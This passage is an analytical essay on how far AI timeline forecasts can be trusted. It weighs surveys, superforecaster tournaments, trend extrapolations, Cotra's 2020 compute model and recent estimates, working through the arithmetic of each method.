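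Who made the forecast ranks second. It has a large effect on the size of the errors but doesn't determine their direction. Without the carmakers' promises, the best-known overshoot would mostly disappear. Whether the forecast was about an ability or its use ranks third. This distinction explains radiology better than any other factor, but it would have led people to expect slower growth in revenue and workplace use of AI than occurred. The order of these two factors is a close call because the companies that promised the most were usually promising products.

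Faster progress since 2024 ranks fourth among the five explanations. It made many recent underestimates larger, but it explains none of the overestimates and came too late to explain some of the biggest early misses. The arithmetic of test scores ranks last. It can produce very large errors when a score is near zero, but it applies only to percentages and is the easiest of the five to correct.

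## How much weight timeline estimates should get

Timeline estimates are forecasts of when AI will reach some very advanced level, such as doing all human work. Nobody can score them yet, so the only evidence of their quality comes from forecasts of nearer events. People use that evidence by shifting the dates, trusting whoever has been accurate, looking for results that bear on the milestone, or extending a trend. The record so far poses problems for each approach.

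### Shifting every date by one factor

If experts were always late, we could shorten all their predicted waits by the same proportion. But their errors run in both directions. In the 2016 ESPAI survey, the forecast for proving publishable theorems (50 years) has a pace ratio of about 5, and the one for folding laundry at a shop worker's speed (5.5 years) has a ratio of about 0.5 at most. The typical ratio for the pair is

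$$\sqrt{5 \times 0.5} \approx 1.6$$

Dividing both waits by 1.6 moves the theorem forecast from 2066 to about 2047, still two decades late. It also moves the laundry forecast from about the end of 2021 to late 2019, making it less accurate. Levermore also found that multiplying or dividing the waits by 1.5 lowered the accuracy across all 32 tasks.

A separate factor for each domain would avoid this, but it needs more data than anyone has. Suppose the pace ratios within a domain typically differ from their average by a factor of three in either direction. To pin that average down to within a factor of 1.5, with 95% confidence, the number of milestones $n$ must satisfy

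$$3^{1.96/\sqrt{n}} \leq 1.5 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \gtrsim 28$$

The 2016 survey had three robot tasks, so the factor would be uncertain by about 3.5 in either direction. The 28 milestones would also have to be independent, and the list would have to include the ones AI hasn't reached.

The correction factor would also have to stay the same over time. AI Digest's respondents forecast the FrontierMath score for the end of 2025 almost exactly, so adjusting their answer for the field's past caution would have made it less accurate. Forecasters also correct themselves. ESPAI respondents moved their date for high-level machine intelligence 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, so applying a correction based on the 2022 answers to the 2023 date would correct part of the same error twice.

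### Trusting the forecasters who were accurate

On all four AI benchmarks in the XPT, the domain experts gave the actual outcome a higher probability than the superforecasters did. If the four outcomes were independent, we could multiply the ratios to see how strongly the results favour the experts. Using the Forecasting Research Institute's figures for MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the Mathematical Olympiad, in that order:

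$$\frac{21.4}{9.3} \times \frac{25}{7.2} \times \frac{43.5}{20.1} \times \frac{8.6}{2.3} \approx 65$$

Someone who began with equal trust in the two groups would end up more than 98% confident in the experts. But the outcomes weren't independent, because the same improvement in language models raised all four results. If that one cause decided everything, the four results are really a single result, and a fair measure of its strength is the typical ratio:

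$$65^{1/4} \approx 2.8$$

Someone who began by trusting both groups equally would then be 74% confident in the experts. The right figure is between the two, probably nearer the lower one. It applies only to who forecasts AI benchmarks better, and those people may not be the best at forecasting when advanced AI will arrive.

To test whether short-run accuracy was linked to long-run views, the XPT's organisers divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the questions resolved so far. They then compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so nobody can yet use the accuracy scores to decide whose view of 2100 to believe. A real link may still exist, hidden by noise in the scores, which are based on only 38 resolved questions, many of them about climate or weapons.

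AI Digest's survey likewise showed no clear link between accuracy and timelines, and Epoch AI suggests a possible reason. Someone who thinks benchmarks measure little of what matters may expect scores to rise quickly but advanced AI to take decades. Epoch AI cites Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who differ on how much benchmarks measure. Benchmark results can't settle a disagreement between people who expect the same scores but interpret them differently.

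Longer-running questions may be more useful. In the XPT, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, and domain experts gave 9%. If he does, we will learn a lot about which group to trust, because the result will favour the experts by a factor of nine. If he doesn't, we will learn almost nothing, because the result will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.1 (0.99/0.91).

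Todd rated the leaders of AI companies the most accurate forecasters of all over 18 months, and Kokotajlo and colleagues give some weight to researchers at these companies who expect AI to automate AI research soon. They reason that if nobody at the companies thought coding could be fully automated by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do is evidence for it. The logic is right, but the evidence is weak because companies with thousands of employees will nearly always have some optimists, and many other researchers expect longer waits.

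### Matching the evidence to the milestone

"Advanced AI" can mean very different things, and a result that matters a great deal for one definition may hardly matter for another. Suppose a milestone requires both digital and physical ability, and each has an independent 50% chance of arriving by 2035. The chance of having both by then is

$$0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$$

Now suppose news from mathematics and software makes the digital half certain. The joint chance rises only to

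$$1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$$

A milestone with two parts is reached only when the later part arrives. If each part independently has the same chance of arriving each year from 2026 until it does, with a median date of 2035, the median date for having both is about 2042. The more abilities a definition requires, the later its date should be, even if each ability alone looks close.

Treating the digital and physical halves as independent is a simplification. AI that is very good at research could speed up work on robots. If so, certainty about the digital half should also raise the odds of the physical half, and the joint chance would be above 50%. How far above depends on whether robotics mainly lacks ideas or mainly lacks data, parts and practice. The record so far gives little reason to assume that it lacks only ideas.

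In the 2023 ESPAI survey, researchers forecast that AI would be able to do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, explains the later date by saying that full automation also requires economic deployment. That can't be the whole explanation, because both survey questions were about when automation would be feasible.

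The order of the questions may matter more. Before forecasting when all occupations would be automated, respondents made forecasts for four of them: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. No such questions came before the one about all tasks. Grace and colleagues mention this difference but don't claim that it caused the gap. But someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate is likely to give a late date for all occupations, and that is the right way to answer, because all occupations are automated only when the hardest one is.

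The same survey also produced a third date. Researchers estimated how far their own area had come towards human-level performance since they began working in it, and continuing at that rate gave a median of 19 more years, or about 2042. The survey's three answers to roughly the same question therefore range from 2042 to 2116, a gap larger than any correction the record could justify. Moving 2116 a few years earlier because AI proved theorems early would leave most of the uncertainty in that date unchanged.

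The mathematics results are good evidence that AI will be able to do the digital part of "every task" sooner than the researchers thought. They are much weaker evidence about physical work such as surgery or wiring a house. Because the 2047 estimate covers both kinds of work, it should move earlier by less than the mathematics record alone would suggest.

Even the digital half covers more than mathematics and code. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations of AI's work on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. The evaluators were experienced in the jobs concerned. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If recent trends continue, the rate for most text-based tasks will reach 88% to 97% by 2030.

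A rough logistic extrapolation supports this. Going from 60% to 70% in 15 months is a rise of 0.44 in log-odds, and another four and a half years or so at that rate leads to about 92%. But this success rate measures "minimally sufficient quality" on tasks that language models can attempt, and 92% still means failing one task in twelve. AI could reach such an average while remaining bad at the few tasks that a whole occupation depends on.

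Some milestones need only software. One is AI that can take over AI research, which many forecasters consider the most important because it could speed up everything after it. Slow progress in robotics is almost irrelevant to this milestone, and the coding and mathematics milestones that arrived early deserve nearly full weight. They don't deserve all of it, because a high score on a benchmark like RE-Bench doesn't show that AI could run a laboratory. As Epoch AI points out, RE-Bench's machine-learning problems are "clean", with quick feedback and little going on in parallel, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code.

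### Extending a trend to a date

Trend lines were more accurate than individual forecasters in the XPT, and people who relied on them predicted many AI benchmark results well. But to turn a trend line into a timeline, a forecaster has to choose which years to fit and decide which point on the line corresponds to the milestone.

Cotra gives an unusually clear example of the choice of years in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). She started from a 50% time horizon of five hours and asked what it would be a year later, at the end of 2026:

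| Years used for the trend | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 212 days | About 16 hours |
| 2024 and 2025 | 118 days | About 43 hours |
| 2025 only | About 3.5 months | About 54 hours |

The longest horizon METR has measured for a public model, 27 hours in November on its newer tasks, falls between the first two rows. Cotra concluded in March that she should have used the most recent year's data. She may be right, but she drew that lesson from one large jump, and a single year's data can also mislead.

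The finish line is harder still. In early 2026 Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the 80% horizon that would let AI replace a company's software engineers from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also shortened his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Starting from the 1.5-hour horizon that LEAP's panel saw in April, and counting 2,000 working hours to a year, the two sets of assumptions give

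$$5.5 \times \log_2\frac{6000}{1.5} \approx 66 \text{ months} \qquad 4 \times \log_2\frac{2000}{1.5} \approx 42 \text{ months}$$

These simple extensions assume no further speed-up, so they give later dates than his own model. They show that two reasonable revisions can make a forecast two years earlier. About six months of that comes from the finish line, which nobody has measured.

Timeline estimates may lack a clear endpoint. Cotra argues that most year-long projects are collections of tasks lasting a few weeks, so AI that could reliably do 80 hours of work might manage much larger projects by dividing them up. She doubts this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task.

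The AI Futures Project has a different method. It compares events with its own scenario, *AI 2027*, and stretches or shrinks the rest of the story to match. The scenario came out in April 2025, about 21 months before the start of 2027, when its rapid take-off from automated coding to superintelligence begins. At 65% of the predicted pace, that wait becomes

$$\frac{21}{0.65} \approx 32 \text{ months}$$

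which puts the start in late 2027 and, by the same sum, the end in mid-2029. The AI Futures Project expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and so moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The method is simple and can be checked, but its result depends heavily on what goes into the average. The take-off would start in May 2027 using 84%, the median of the individual predictions, or in April 2028 using 58%, the lowest of the category averages. A critic on Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflects benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while the speed-up of software research was at only 17% of the prediction. Using that figure alone would delay the take-off to 2035. Nine months later, METR's estimate for Anthropic put a closely related measure ahead of the scenario. A multiplier that varies this much is useful for showing that a scenario is roughly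 on course, but much less useful for choosing between 2027 and 2030.

### Cotra's 2020 model

The best-known timeline model of the early 2020s shows how one input can make a careful forecast badly wrong. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to train AI as capable as a person, using a weighted average of several comparisons with biology, such as the computing power of the human brain. She then projected when companies would be able to afford that much "effective compute", the amount of computing multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. Her central date was in the 2050s.

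According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, much of Cotra's model has held up. Spending and hardware prices have moved roughly as she expected, and more computing has driven progress. Her large error was assuming that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 200%.

Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the computing needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months. That is an improvement of 68% a year:

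$$2^{12/16} \approx 1.68$$

Cotra lowered the estimated rate of efficiency improvement further because many researchers had worked directly on image recognition, while nobody could yet work directly on training human-level AI. Her reasoning was sensible, but it led her to adjust the estimate in the wrong direction. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found most of the gains.

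A simplified version shows how much this matters. Suppose effective compute had to grow a trillionfold from 2020, roughly the distance the model had to cover, at a constant rate of $g$ times a year. The wait is $12/\log_{10} g$ years:

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Other inputs | Growth in effective compute | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% a year | Cotra's | 3.6 times a year | 22 years |
| 68% a year | Cotra's | 4.7 times a year | 18 years |
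| 200% a year | Cotra's | 8.3 times a year | 13 years |
| 200% a year | Corrected | 10.7 times a year | 12 years |

Correcting only the assumption about algorithms removes nearly all of the model's error. Cotra had warned readers that of the model's four main components, this was the one she had "spent the least time thinking about". But the model used a single value for it where a range would have been better, as Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research argued at the time of the later debate. Partly as a result, the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical estimate.

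A 2025 recalculation with the corrected inputs, using a later version of the model, gave 2030. Human-level AI hasn't arrived, so the new date agrees only with current opinion and isn't evidence that the method works. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggests that if Cotra had got the algorithms right in 2020, she might have adjusted something else to keep the answer sounding reasonable. Nobody can test that, but it is a risk for any model with many uncertain inputs and an answer that people will judge by how it sounds.

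Newer models have the same weakness. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that improvements to the model since April 2025, mostly in how it represented the automation of AI research, moved the median date for fully automated coding by three to five years. Most real-world events have changed such estimates by less.

### Whether the skill carries over to politics

Successful AI forecasters have mostly predicted what AI can do, and Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that this skill may not extend to the politics around it. The main example is Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, which correctly predicted chatbots, models that reason by writing notes to themselves, AI agents, and the size of training runs in 2024. It wrongly predicted a large surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological camps. *AI 2027* likewise predicted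 that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but they still compete with one another.

Nardo's list is hand-picked and has no probabilities to score, so it can't show how large the difference is. Nardo also takes the fact that *AI 2027* came with wider ranges than the 2021 essay as a sign that the future is getting harder to predict. That argument is weaker, since the writers may just have become more careful. The basic point is still plausible, because there is no long trend line for how voters will respond to an AI accident or whether the United States and China will negotiate.

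It also affects the dates directly, since the AI Futures Project's forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Suppose there is a 60% chance of some milestone in 2027 on that assumption, and a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule it out. The actual chance is

$$0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.42$$

The 30% is a political forecast, and a good record on benchmarks does little to support it.

### Comparing the current estimates

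| Forecasters | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| ESPAI researchers, October 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 |
| AI Digest respondents, around the start of 2025 | The same | Half expected it by 2030 |
| Prediction markets and compute-based models, early 2026 | AGI, under various definitions | Central estimates in the 2030s |
| LEAP experts, April to May 2026 | AI outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work | Median of 2050, if before 2100 |
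| LEAP superforecasters, April to May 2026 | The same | Median of 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would choose over the best human team | Likely in 2027, without a slowdown |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028, without a slowdown |

LEAP asked its panel when more than half its members would agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100, and the median date of 2050 assumes that it does. Without that assumption, the median is the date by which the conditional forecast reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8). The Forecasting Research Institute gives conditional dates of 2050 for 50% and 2065 for 75%, so the unconditional median is roughly 2057.

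LEAP also requires the system to be on sale, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. These conditions add some delay, since a laboratory could have such a system before selling it. But they can't explain a gap of more than 20 years, especially as the AI Futures Project sets a higher standard for white-collar work. It requires AI that beats top experts at virtually everything, while LEAP requires AI that beats a professional at the 90th percentile on 90% of the non-physical tasks in each occupation.

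The best argument for moving towards LEAP's date is that AI has to succeed in every mainly non-physical occupation, including those with poor feedback, few written records and serious consequences for mistakes. Radiology shows that a profession can last long after AI masters its most visible task. LEAP's panel is also large and varied, so its forecast doesn't depend on any single model or report.

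However, the survey closed on 11 May 2026, before most of the year's mathematics results and before METR's report on Anthropic. AI had almost reached the time horizon that the same respondents forecast for December before the survey ended. The respondents do revise their views, but slowly. In nine months, the experts' average forecast of AI's importance in 2040 rose by only 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, and the superforecasters' by 0.4. If the panel answered again today, its median would probably be earlier.

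The case for the AI Futures Project's date is that it uses the newest evidence about the ability that matters most for its milestone, and that the project's scenario has matched events more closely than most forecasts have. Lifland and colleagues use METR's estimate to calculate that progress at Anthropic is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. They then extend several trends, including AI's ability to judge research ideas, the speed-up that staff report and the share of research tasks that AI has automated. Most of these extrapolations give a date in the second half of 2027 or in 2028.

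The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because several of the trends rely on Anthropic's own figures. At the low end of METR's wide range, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.2. A speed-up as large as the new estimate had also been very unlikely under the forecasters' own model. They kept only the model runs that matched the estimate, which gave a median of February 2027, and have not worked out why the model was wrong. A surprise that large is a good reason to move the date earlier, but also to allow for a wider range of dates.

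Cotra responds to surprises more cautiously. In August she judged that AI was reaching her 2026 milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics well ahead and party planning and video about on track. But in her review for Planned Obsolescence she declined to raise her odds of extreme outcomes mechanically, because she had chosen milestones that were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI. Some forecasters she respects had also told her in January that her predictions were too bold. She is right not to raise the odds mechanically, but that doesn't justify leaving them unchanged. In March, after the jump in time horizons, she said that a 10% chance of fully automated AI research by the end of the year again seemed about right.

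One way to combine such different views is to decide how much to trust each. Take AI that can do essentially all white-collar work by the end of 2027. Lifland and colleagues give this about 50%, and suppose the LEAP experts would give 3%. Someone who puts a quarter of their trust in the first forecast and the rest in the second gets

$$0.25 \times 0.50 + 0.75 \times 0.03 \approx 0.15$$

If they put only a tenth of their trust in the first, they get about 8%. A weight in that range seems a reasonable starting point, because the forecasters who expect faster progress have been closer on software but rely on one uncertain report and assume that nobody slows down. The resulting chance is well below 50% but still several times what the larger panel's forecast would imply. For a milestone that also needs capable robots, the chance by 2027 should be far lower.
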